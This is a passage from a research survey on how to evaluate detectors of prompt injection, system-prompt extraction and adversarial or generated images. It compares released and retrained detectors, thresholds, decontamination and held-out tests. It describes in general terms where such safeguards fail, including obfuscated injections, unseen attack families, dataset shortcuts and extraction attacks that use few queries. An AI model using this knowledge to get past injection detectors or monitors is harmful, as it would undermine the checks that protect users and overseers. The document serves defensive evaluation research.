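| Detector | As released | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 9.7% | 29.2% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved both text classifiers. PIGuard caught 1.2% of the malicious tool outputs as released and 80.9% after fine-tuning. The released model's rate is similar to the 2.1% that Liu measured with AgentDojo's own attacks.

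This improvement carried over to a new format. The fine-tuning data were ordinary documents and chats, while the agent's tools returned structured records. This is some evidence against a strong reading of Liu's conclusion that the form of the training inputs matters much more than the attack strings. The results may differ because of the amount and kind of training. PIGuard's original data had InjecAgent's attacks in only 111 short prompts, while Szczepaniak and colleagues used thousands of attacks inside longer texts.

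By contrast, PIShield's released probe was the weakest of the three on documents and the strongest on live traffic, even though its threshold there gave an FPR of only 0.45%. The difference probably comes from the kind of benign text in each test. On the document test, at its native threshold, the released probe flagged 97.6% of the benign examples from one chat dataset and none from Wikipedia. It seems to respond to any instruction, which causes false alarms on chat prompts but works well on tool outputs, where instructions are unusual.

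The refitted probe did much worse on live traffic, which Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute to a mismatch in input length. They refitted it on texts cut off at 256 tokens, then applied it to tool outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. PIShield uses the activations at the last token, which depend on all the text before it. In the live test, that token could come thousands of tokens later than in training, so the new weights had never been fitted to activations that depend on so much text.

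Other work makes this explanation plausible. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. However, PIShield can handle long text to some extent. In *LongPIBench*'s paper-review task, it raised no false alarms and missed 34% of the attacks.

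But length may not fully explain the result. The median tool output was 597 characters, probably fewer than 256 tokens, and the cut-off doesn't affect outputs that short. Refitting may also have weakened the probe's general response to instructions, which had caused false alarms on chats but was useful on tool outputs. Refitting the probe at the full length and running it again would help to settle this. Until then, the 29.2% is a fair result for this refitted probe, but not for refitting in general.

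### Why DeFuse missed its target threshold

Szczepaniak and colleagues also built their own detector, DeFuse, for conditional injections. It divides a text into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each one with a simple classifier and keeps the highest score. On the document test it caught 99.6% of the attacks at 1% FPR, but on live traffic 25.8% of the attacks still succeeded.

The main problem was the threshold. About 4.5% of the benign tool outputs scored 0.9999 or more, so close together that no threshold gave an FPR near 1%. The researchers' procedure fell back to a much stricter threshold with an FPR of 0.10%, which let many attacks through. When they allowed an FPR of 5%, only 3.0% of the attacks succeeded.

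Keeping the highest window score also makes the right threshold depend on length. If each window has a probability p of causing a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a document with N windows has a false-alarm probability of:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A 2,000-word document has about 400 windows, so even a 1% false-alarm rate per window gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. This calculation assumes the windows are independent, which they aren't because they overlap, but the measured pattern is similar. At a threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 6.4% of benign 20-word documents and every benign 2,000-word document. Its AUROC stayed above 0.99, so it still ranked documents well, but one fixed threshold couldn't work for both lengths.

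Solving the formula for p shows that an overall FPR of 5% on the 2,000-word document requires an FPR of about 0.013% in each window. DeFuse therefore needs a stricter threshold for longer documents, even with more training on the same attacks.

### Removing attacks that the detector saw in training

A retrained detector can get a high score partly by memorising attack sentences. To prevent this, evaluators decontaminate the test set by removing attacks that also appear in the training data.

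Szczepaniak and colleagues had already kept related attacks together when they divided the data. Each attack had a conditional and an ordinary version, and both went into either the training set or the test set. This wasn't sufficient, because their generator had reused the same sentences under different identifiers. They therefore compared the texts themselves and removed any conditional test attack that matched a training attack, contained one or formed part of one. That took out 131 of 1,998 test rows, or 6.6%. (The results use 1,870 rows, three more than this subtraction leaves, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

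The 2,002 test rows of ordinary injections contained only 927 different attack texts, and all of these overlapped with the training data, 68.2% of the rows word for word and the rest in part. Removing the overlapping rows would have left nothing to test, so Szczepaniak and colleagues leave ordinary injections out of their main detection results for the retrained detectors. Their appendix does include some figures, such as a detection rate of 94.3% on ordinary injections for the fine-tuned PIGuard, but memorisation may have inflated them. It may also have inflated the appendix's combined scores, such as an F1 of 0.991 for the refitted PIShield, because half of the attacks behind them are ordinary injections.

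The live results may have a milder version of this problem, because an attack sentence used in training is still familiar to a detector when it appears inside a tool output. Szczepaniak and colleagues consider their live results for ordinary injections unaffected, because the detectors were screening AgentDojo outputs and not the test documents. But the live test started with 2,002 attack pairs, the same number as the document test had before decontamination. If these are the same pairs, the live figures for both kinds of injection include some attacks that the retrained detectors were trained on.

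Decontamination also removes only overlapping text. The remaining conditional injections come from the same generator as the training attacks and have the same nine kinds of goal. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe the gains from retraining as strictly in-distribution. The rise from 52.7% to 87.8% for Prompt Guard 2 is therefore good evidence that it can learn this attack family from examples, but it does not show how well the retrained detector would do against a different family.

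## When is it fair to compare released and retrained detectors?

A table of detector scores can help answer two questions. A team choosing a detector to download wants to know which one works best on inputs like its own. The natural way to answer this product question is to run every detector as released. A researcher wants to know which design learns best from the same examples. Answering this method question requires training every design on the same data.

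Many comparisons mix released and retrained detectors. An evaluator trains a new detector on part of a benchmark, then compares it on the rest with older detectors run as released. If the new detector does better, the evaluator can't tell whether it would still do better on inputs less like its training data, or whether the older designs would have done as well with the same training.

The difference can be very large. Some of the clearest evidence comes from detectors that separate AI-generated images from real photographs. Comparing them raises the same problem, although a generated image isn't an attack on an AI system. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 253,200 images, half of them real and half from 26 recent image generators. They tested fifteen published detectors with their released weights, then again after retraining them on 12,660 of the images. They also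 trained a new detector, MAFDNet. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the detectors; guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Released | Trained on AIGI-26 |
|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 55.4 | 67.2 |
| CNND | 52.8 | 84.8 |
| LTD | 50.0 | 87.1 |
| AIDE | 49.7 | 87.1 |
| MAFDNet | none | 88.5 |

MAFDNet leads the best released rival by 33.1 points and the best retrained rivals by 1.4. The released scores are also a poor guide to how well the designs perform after retraining. FreqNet is the most accurate of the fifteen as released but comes tenth after retraining, while AIDE moves from thirteenth to joint first. New thresholds alone wouldn't have fixed the released detectors, because they ranked generated images only slightly above real ones.

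### The case for each kind of test

Most teams that install a detector probably never retrain it, since retraining takes labelled attacks, computing power and some expertise. For them the training data are part of the product. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, attribute their injection detector's strong results to carefully curated training data and larger models. Retraining every detector on the same data would remove the benefit of that curation, which a buyer would want to keep. Comparing detectors as released can still be unfair, because some makers trained on the benchmark before release, as Liu found with PIGuard.

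Sometimes the training data are part of the method too. *GlobalForge* (2026), which introduces another detector of generated images, compares it with twelve others and uses six of them as released. Four of those six have specially constructed training sets, and the other two use training procedures that don't fit a standard real-or-fake setup. Retraining any of the six without these would arguably test a different method.

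The researchers were able to retrain the other six competing detectors, and did so on the same data as their own. The scores below are balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on real images and accuracy on fake ones), averaged over eight groups of images from outside the training set.

| Detector | Released | Retrained on shared data |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 61.8 | 59.5 |
| FatFormer | 56.0 | 59.6 |
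| Effort | 52.4 | 63.3 |
| AIDE | 50.7 | 61.3 |
| UnivFD | 43.6 | 62.5 |
| SAFE | 42.7 | 60.5 |

Of the six detectors, NPR scores highest as released and lowest after retraining. The released scores span 19 points and the retrained scores span less than 4, so much of the original spread probably came from differences in training rather than design.

Researchers who want to isolate a method's effect can change one component at a time. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this with a new classifier and a new training set that includes clean counterparts of the attacked conversations, called "clean twins". The standard probe ranked attacks against their twins with a median AUROC of 0.87. The new classifier reached 0.92 on the old training data and 0.98 on the new data, so the classifier and the data each accounted for about half of the gain.

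By contrast, most of the reduction in false alarms came from the training set. The standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and the full new system flagged 17%, but the new classifier still flagged most of them when trained on only the old data. Without this middle condition, a reader might have credited the whole reduction to the new classifier.

### Trained and released detectors in PIDS-Bench

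*PIDS-Bench* includes both kinds of detector. It trains three on 27,093 of its own prompts: DeBERTa-v3-FT, the smaller language model DistilBERT, and a logistic regression on word frequencies. It also tests two released injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, at their native thresholds. For comparison, it adds Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, which it classes as broader safety filters, also at native settings.

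The developers chose thresholds for their own detectors by maximising F1 on a separate validation set. F1, which combines precision and the detection rate, can be written as:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A detector with 120 true positives, 10 false positives and 80 false negatives has an F1 of 240 / 330, or 0.73. F1 doesn't depend on true negatives, so choosing a threshold by F1 doesn't hold the FPR to any particular limit.

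The chosen thresholds were unstable. Over five training runs of DeBERTa-v3-FT, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 hardly changed. The main results therefore use a threshold of 0.5, at which the trained detectors flag between 1.2% and 5.1% of ordinary benign prompts.

In the table, "refitted" means the developers kept the released weights but chose the threshold by F1 on the benchmark's validation set. The last two columns are percentages. The obfuscated attacks use tricks such as digits in place of letters or invisible characters. The look-alikes are harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts.

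| Detector | Weights and threshold | F1, main test | Obfuscated attacks caught | Benign look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | trained here, 0.5 | 0.988 | 98.7 | 38.3 |
| DistilBERT | trained here, 0.5 | 0.983 | 98.8 | 47.0 |
| Word frequencies | trained here, 0.5 | 0.966 | 96.5 | 40.9 |
| ProtectAI v2 | released, native | 0.904 | 90.6 | 21.6 |
| ProtectAI v2 | released, refitted | 0.929 | 96.5 | 32.2 |
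| DeBERTa-PI | released, native | 0.804 | 97.0 | 80.4 |
| DeBERTa-PI | released, refitted | 0.813 | 94.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | released, native | 0.569 | 48.4 | 18.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | released, native | 0.539 | 32.3 | 15.2 |

All three trained detectors lead on the main test, and exposure to the benchmark's data probably explains most of that lead. DeBERTa-v3-FT and ProtectAI v2 start from the same base model, so architecture probably doesn't explain the 0.085 gap in F1 between them. Refitting ProtectAI v2's threshold closes about 0.025 of it. The rest comes from differences in the models' weights, which result from differences in training data and procedure.

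The word-frequency model is further evidence, because it beats ProtectAI v2 on prompts from the sources it was trained on despite having no pretrained knowledge of language. The trained detectors may also have learned something about writing style, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign prompt in the main corpus.

Exposure during training is a weaker explanation for the gap on obfuscated attacks, because changing only the threshold raised ProtectAI v2 from 90.6% to 96.5%, level with the word-frequency model. The new threshold also made it flag 50% more look-alikes. The trained detectors scored 97% to 99%, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so these scores show only that they can handle familiar tricks.

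Training on the benchmark gave no visible advantage on the look-alikes. The trained detectors flag 38% to 47% of them, more than ProtectAI v2 does at either threshold. Prompt Guard 2 flags the fewest, but it also misses 63% of the attacks in the main test, so its low rate isn't a clear sign that it can tell look-alikes from attacks.

Prompt Guard 2's low F1 is hard to interpret for other reasons. The model is designed to detect direct overrides, which make up only 29% of the benchmark's injections. Its native threshold may also be wrong for these prompts, as it was in the tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues. PIDS-Bench didn't try another threshold, on the grounds that the model gives only verdicts, although the model also produces scores.

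The developers rightly compare detectors only within each group. To determine which method is better, they would need to train the released detectors on the same 27,093 prompts.

### When outsiders retrain a detector badly

Even then, the result would depend on how well they did the training. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,975 images, along with audio and video, that people had flagged as possible deepfakes in 2024. They fine-tuned nine open-source detectors on 60% of the data and tested them on the other 40%. They used the original developers' recommended training settings where there were any.

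Retraining raised the audio detectors' accuracy from 36–48% as released to 82–86%, but it didn't improve two of the three image detectors.

| Image detector | Accuracy as released, all images | Accuracy after fine-tuning, 40% test set |
|---|---|---|
| UFD | 63% | 63% |
| DistilDIRE | 61% | 61% |
| NPR | 47% | 69% |

About 61% of the images are fake, so a detector that called everything fake would do about as well as UFD and DistilDIRE. UFD did almost exactly that, flagging 99% of the real images as fake before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. NPR's 69% is also doubtful, because the supplement gives 58% for the same test and the paper's text puts the best fine-tuned image detector at 63%.

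The best commercial image detector scored 82% in the main results, which suggested a wide gap between open and commercial systems. Chandra and colleagues thought the image detectors had too little training data to adapt.

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, showed that the data was enough to do much better. They used the same split of 1,161 training images and 789 test images, and held back 116 of the training images to choose their settings. They started from UFD's basic method, a simple classifier on top of a standard pretrained vision model, and reached 81% accuracy.

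In their search, accuracy on the held-back images depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step). With the same vision model, pretraining and schedule, a rate of 0.001 gave 60.7% accuracy, 0.0001 gave 64.1% and 0.00001 gave 83.8%. Someone who tried only 0.001 could easily have concluded that the method didn't work on real deepfakes.

Castaneda and colleagues attribute the rise from 63% to 81% to better-tuned hyperparameters, but they also changed the method. UFD trains a single layer on top of a fixed vision model, whereas they tried three different vision models and updated all the weights, after fixed models did worse in preliminary experiments. Both changes could have contributed to the 18-point gain, and their experiments don't separate the effects. The result does show that the original 63% was a poor estimate of what this family of detectors could learn from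 the data.

The comparison with the commercial system, 81% against 82%, has the opposite problem. Castaneda and colleagues trained on 60% of the benchmark, whereas the commercial vendors never saw the test data, so this is a comparison of a retrained detector with released ones. Chandra and colleagues also scored the leading commercial systems on the full dataset, not only on the 40% test set, and their supplement lists another commercial image detector at 86%.

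The two detectors also make different kinds of error, despite their similar accuracies. The commercial detector has a precision of 99% and catches 71% of the fakes. With 1,208 fake and 767 real images, it catches about 858 fakes and flags about 9 real images, for an FPR of roughly 1%. The closest available figure for the best retrained detector is a detection rate of just over 30% with no false alarms. Its detection rate at 1% FPR would be higher, but possibly still well below 71%.

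### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of methods starts with the same training data. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a contest for detecting synthetic speech, has two conditions. In the closed condition, all teams use the same training and development sets. In the open condition, teams may add outside data and pretrained models. Some of those pretrained models were trained on Librispeech, a public speech collection, so the organisers removed test speakers who also appear in it.

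*USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports one team's results on verifying a speaker's identity while rejecting fake speech. The team's error cost, where lower is better, was 0.2814 under the closed rules and 0.0756 under the open ones. A table that mixed entries from the two conditions would mostly show which teams had used more resources.

Every method also needs the same tuning budget, even when all of them use the same data. In the closed condition of the same contest, *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports that giving the baseline detector longer audio clips cut its error cost by 24%. A competitor who left the baseline at its default clip length would have had a weaker baseline to beat.

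MAFDNet's 1.4-point lead is open to the same doubt. Ding and colleagues retrained its rivals with their published settings and no further tuning, but they tried six widths for MAFDNet. Three widths beat the best rivals' 87.1% and three fell below it, with scores from 78.6% to 88.5%. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they apparently chose the width using test images.

Choosing among a model's saved versions (checkpoints) by their test scores has a similar effect. In *Look Closer* (2026), a study of generated-image detectors, one training run scored 71.3 on a difficult test set when the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on that set, and 68.0 with the checkpoint already saved as the run's best. The difference is more than twice MAFDNet's lead. An equal budget therefore means trying a similar number of settings for each method, choosing among them on validation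 data, and using the test set only at the end.

Detection rates also need to be compared at the same FPR. *PVDetector* (2026), which introduces an injection detector for agents with a narrow purpose, sets the threshold of every method that needs one to allow an FPR of at most 1%. This is much fairer than mixing native thresholds with tuned ones, but the paper uses only 100 benign queries, and confirming a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299. Two detectors with the same nominal limit could therefore have quite different actual FPRs, so the evaluator should also report the FPR measured on separate benign inputs.

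Finally, the table should show every detector both as released and retrained wherever possible, with the new detector's own score in the retrained column. For the released version, it helps to report results at both the native and recalibrated thresholds, since changing the threshold and changing the weights fix different faults. Some cells will stay empty because an outsider can't retrain a closed commercial system, and a new detector trained only on the benchmark has no released version to test. The new detector's developers can still test how it would perform for a buyer by training it on other data, fixing its threshold, and then running it on the benchmark.

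## Does a retrained detector catch attacks it was not trained on?

A retrained detector sometimes catches attacks it was not trained on, depending on how much they differ from the training attacks and whether the benign inputs are also new. Evaluators use at least four kinds of test, and a detector can score almost perfectly on one and badly on another.

### Four ways to split the data

| Test split | What is new in the test set | What a high score rules out |
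|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual inputs | The detector only stored its training inputs |
| Unseen items from the same source | The attack texts as well | It only memorised attack sentences |
| Held-out attack family | The method that produced the attacks | It relies only on quirks of the methods in training |
| Held-out dataset | Everything from one source, including its format and any benign inputs | It only recognises the sources in training |

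In cross-validation, a common form of random split, the evaluator divides the inputs into, say, five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. Even this basic test fails if the same text appears in two parts, as happened with the reused attack sentences that Szczepaniak and colleagues had to remove.

New attacks from the same source as the training data are often only slightly harder to detect. For example, PIGuard's detection rate on BIPIA fell by less than three points when Liu left out the attacks it was trained on.

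Holding out a dataset and holding out an attack family test different things. A new dataset may still contain kinds of jailbreak that the detector trained on, and a test on a new attack family may reuse the benign inputs from training. The most demanding test would hold out both the dataset and the attack family.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared several of these splits on the same data. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract a secret password and plainly harmful requests. The benign ones are mostly emails and ordinary chatbot prompts.

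Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a linear probe to the 4,096 final-layer activations at the end of the user's message. For the held-out test, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. Fomin merged two datasets because they were so alike, which left 17 rounds.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, so new items from familiar sources made no difference. It fell to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training, which means the probe ranked about 9% of attack–benign pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation.

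Fomin found the same pattern with three other language models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four probes score nearly perfectly in cross-validation, so cross-validation does not reveal that the two Qwen probes do much worse on new data. The held-out scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin used held-out accuracy to choose which layer to probe in the Gemma and Qwen models.

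The gap also varies a lot between datasets. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Tested on new items, dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

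The two columns use different samples of each dataset, which could explain the small gaps for Deepset and SafeGuard. The gaps of 17 to 25 points on the other four datasets are much too large to come from sampling differences.

Among the datasets that contain only attacks, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent and 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The InjecAgent attacks sit inside tool calls, while the benchmark's all-benign datasets are emails and ordinary prompts, so a probe could score well by flagging every tool call without detecting the injections. The equivalent probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, which suggests that the Llama result was partly luck.

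### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign inputs. On these eleven, a probe can label every input correctly by identifying which dataset it came from.

Mosscap makes it especially easy for a probe to learn a shortcut. Its prompts all try to get a password out of a chatbot, and all come with the same system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), which gives the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe that responds to this system prompt can label every Mosscap item correctly without learning anything about password theft. Cross-validation doesn't remove the shortcut, because the same system prompt appears in both the training and the test data, but holding Mosscap out of training does.

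Holding out a dataset can also make a shortcut hurt the probe's score. The probe flagged 17.4% of Enron's ordinary business emails when Enron was held out, compared with 0.8% when it was in training. This may be because, without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data come from two datasets in which nearly all the items are attacks, so the probe could learn to associate emails with attacks. A held-out score can therefore be too pessimistic for a team whose training data include plenty of benign emails.

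To check how recognisable the datasets are, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of mostly inactive features, each ideally representing one concept. With the ordinary activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

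This proves that the shortcut is available, but not that it causes the gap. Fomin looked for features that depend on it by comparing each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset is missing:

retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature that works equally well everywhere has a retention near 1. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts. Removing them changed the average held-out AUROC on datasets with both classes from 0.867 to 0.866, although it should have improved the results if the shortcuts caused the gap. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts explain the gap.

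On five datasets with substantial numbers of both attacks and benign inputs, the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points, so single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap. Part of it may come from differing definitions of an attack. Some datasets use the label for any harmful request, and others for attempts to override instructions.

### Seven remedies that didn't close the gap

Fomin then tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its training sources. The first six rows of the table are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last is for Gemma-3-27B.

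| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign inputs | 0.0 or −0.1 |
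| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy, which deletes the directions that identify a dataset, lowered accuracy. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from deleting these particular directions. They apparently also help to identify attacks, so deleting them removes useful information along with the shortcut.

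Fomin tuned the seven remedies only moderately, so better settings might help. All seven work with the existing prompts. Fomin didn't try adding benign counterparts of the attacks, the "clean twins" that greatly reduced false alarms in the conversation probes described earlier. That would address the problem more directly, because a detector can't infer the label from a format that appears with both labels.

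Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. This lowered accuracy on indirect injections by only 0.7 points more than holding out one dataset at a time, and on jailbreaks by 1.0 point more, so training on other datasets in the same category had helped very little. Accuracy on harmful requests, however, fell by 26.5 points more, probably because the two datasets in that category are very similar. For indirect injections and jailbreaks, the source of the data seems to matter at least as much as the type of attack.

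### Larger losses at a strict threshold

When a detector is tested on new kinds of data, its detection rate at a low false-positive rate (FPR) can fall much more than its AUROC. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets and tested them on other datasets. Their DeBERTa detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 on new prompts from the training sources to 0.854 on a mixture of HarmBench attacks and ordinary instructions, while its detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 74% to 34%.

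The 74% is a rough figure because each home test set had only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms. But another of their detectors had a similar drop in detection at a looser limit of 5% FPR. It combined RoBERTa, a language model of similar size, with hand-written rules about suspicious instructions. It caught 96% of the attacks from its training sources and 31% of those in Qualifire, a much larger held-out dataset.

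These rates also depend on setting a new threshold for each test set, and the best threshold can vary widely. In Fomin's held-out tests, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on jayavibhav.

Fomin's comparison with Prompt Guard 2 also depends on the threshold. The held-out probe, at its default threshold of 0.5, caught 66.7% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of benign inputs, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and flagged 0.4%. When the probe's threshold was raised so that it also flagged 0.4% of benign inputs, it caught 20.5% of the injections. Prompt Guard 2 may have had an advantage if Meta trained it on any of these datasets.

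A detector can score higher on new data than on its home test. Akinrele and Gowda also trained a simple word-frequency model, which had an AUROC of 0.896 on its home test. Its AUROC fell to 0.673 on the HarmBench mixture but rose to 0.923 on a set that combined injections with NotInject's harmless sentences, probably because those injections contain unusually distinctive words. A single held-out dataset can therefore make a detector look better or worse than most others would.

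### A detector of system-prompt theft

Other studies report much better results on unseen attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, which tries to stop users from extracting a chatbot's system prompt. AdvGuard checks each query separately and also links similar queries from the same session into a cluster. A small neural network then classifies the cluster based on the strength and arrangement of the links.

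The cluster classifier was tested on each of four attack families after training on the other three. One family paraphrases requests for the system prompt, one optimises queries on stand-in models, one trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, and one repeatedly mutates existing prompts. The classifier caught 99.90% of the clusters from the optimised attack and every cluster from the other three, for a mean of 99.98%. It raised no false alarms in any round.

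The four methods produce very different queries, but the differences may have little effect on AdvGuard because its cluster classifier uses only the similarity between queries, not their wording. All four attacks can send many related queries in a session, which is the pattern AdvGuard is designed to detect. The result is good evidence that this pattern isn't specific to one method. It is weaker evidence about attacks that need only a few queries, because the classifier examines only clusters of at least 30. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions and very varied queries could escape detection.

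The benign prompts weren't from a new source either, because Nayan and colleagues split one pool into training, validation and test sets. Each test had roughly 1,000 benign clusters and no false alarms, so the true FPR is probably below 0.3% for clusters from that pool, but it could be higher for other users. In a separate test, they mixed all four attacks into real conversations. AdvGuard's FPR was 0.10% on one collection of conversations and 3.40% on WildChat. These rates are per query rather than per cluster, so they aren't directly comparable with the zero in the held-out test, but they vary considerably with the benign source.

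### Image detectors trained on one attack

With images, researchers can run every attack on the same pictures, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the attack method. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a detector for models that match images to text descriptions. The detector measures how strongly an image matches each of a fixed set of general descriptions, then summarises the pattern in 43 numbers for a small classifier.

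The detector was trained on PGD images and tested on four other attacks, using three image datasets and three models. The AUROC was between 0.901 and 0.998 in all 36 combinations of attack, dataset and model. The table compares the average of the nine results for each attack with the results of detectors trained on that attack.

| Test attack | AUROC, trained on the same attack | AUROC, trained only on PGD |
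|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

The loss is smallest for AutoAttack and MI-FGSM, the attacks most like PGD. All three change pixel values within a fixed limit, which was the same for each here. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no such limit. Flow bends the image by moving its pixels. Of the four attacks other than PGD, it is the easiest to detect when the detector has been trained on it and the hardest when it has not.

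Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give detection rates for the unseen attacks, but a cut-down version of their detector offers a rough guide. Its AUROC on PGD images was 0.947, close to the averages for two of the unseen attacks, and it caught 74% of those images at 5% FPR. Performance on the unseen attacks could be similar, with about a quarter of them missed. The experiment also doesn't test new benign data, because the clean test images came from the same collections as the training images.

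Older image detectors sometimes did much worse on attacks they weren't trained on. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, trained three detectors on the single-step fast gradient method and tested them on other attacks. One of the three looks for unnatural pixel statistics. On CIFAR-10, it caught 93% to 94% of the attacks from two multi-step variants of the same method, but only 8% to 10% of those from AutoAttack, Carlini–Wagner and two other methods. When trained on each of those four attacks, it caught over 99%, so the pixels did contain evidence of them that the detector hadn't learned to use from the fast gradient method.

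Their own detector, which follows how an image's representation changes from layer to layer, caught 92% to 99% of the same four attacks without training on them. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, it caught only 73% to 75%. All these rates count only attacks that fooled the image classifier. How well a detector catches new attacks therefore depends on the features it uses and the model it protects, as well as on the attacks.

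A change that helps a detector catch the attacks it was trained on can make it worse at catching others. Karkar and colleagues changed how they trained the protected network, which raised their detector's average accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 attacks that it had been trained on. But when they trained the detector only on the fast gradient method, the same change cut its accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images from 93.2% to 75.2%. They suggest that the change made the features less varied on the training attack, so the detector learned less that applied to other attacks.

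### What a held-out result supports

A good result on held-out attacks supports a claim about new attacks that differ from the training attacks in roughly the way the held-out ones did. How far the result extends depends on what signal the detector uses and whether the held-out attacks changed that signal. AdvGuard's four families differ much more in wording than in the pattern of repeated queries, while Flow and PGD change the image in different ways.

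The number of attack families or datasets also matters more than the number of test items. Suppose a detector fails against a fraction q of all attack families. The chance that it catches four families chosen at random is (1 − q)⁴, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 53%. A detector that catches all four could therefore still fail against half of all families, even if the test contains thousands of examples from each of the four. This is only an illustration, because the families in real tests aren't a random sample.

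Fomin reports an AUROC of 0.912 for the Llama probe on held-out datasets, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The interval is narrow because it treats about 105,000 prompts as the sample and doesn't account for variation between datasets. AUROC within single held-out datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so a team can't expect 0.912 on its own data.

A held-out result does not predict the false-positive rate in a new application, particularly if the benign test data came from the training pool. Attacks that are new to the detector are also still static, meaning they were not optimised against it. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far optimised attacks against their detector, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.77 to 0.82, well below its scores on unfamiliar static attacks.

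## How should per-attack accuracy and detection rates be read?

Papers that test a detector on several attack families often report one accuracy figure for each family. As explained earlier, accuracy is a weighted average of the results on attacks and on benign inputs:

accuracy = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Here p is the share of attacks in the test set. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, derive the same formula for medical tests. One heart disease test in their paper was 71% accurate in a study where 65% of patients had the disease, but would be about 89% accurate in a group where 5% have it.

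### What accuracy leaves open

Many detector benchmarks contain equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. In that case p is ½, and the formula becomes:

detection rate − FPR = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 75% then means that the detection rate is 50 points higher than the FPR, but very different detectors fit that description.

| Detection rate | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 75% |
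| 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

A detector with the rates in the top row misses half of the attacks but never interrupts a legitimate user. One with the rates in the bottom row catches every attack but also flags half of the benign inputs, so most teams would have to turn it off. Even a detector with 95% accuracy can have an FPR of 10%.

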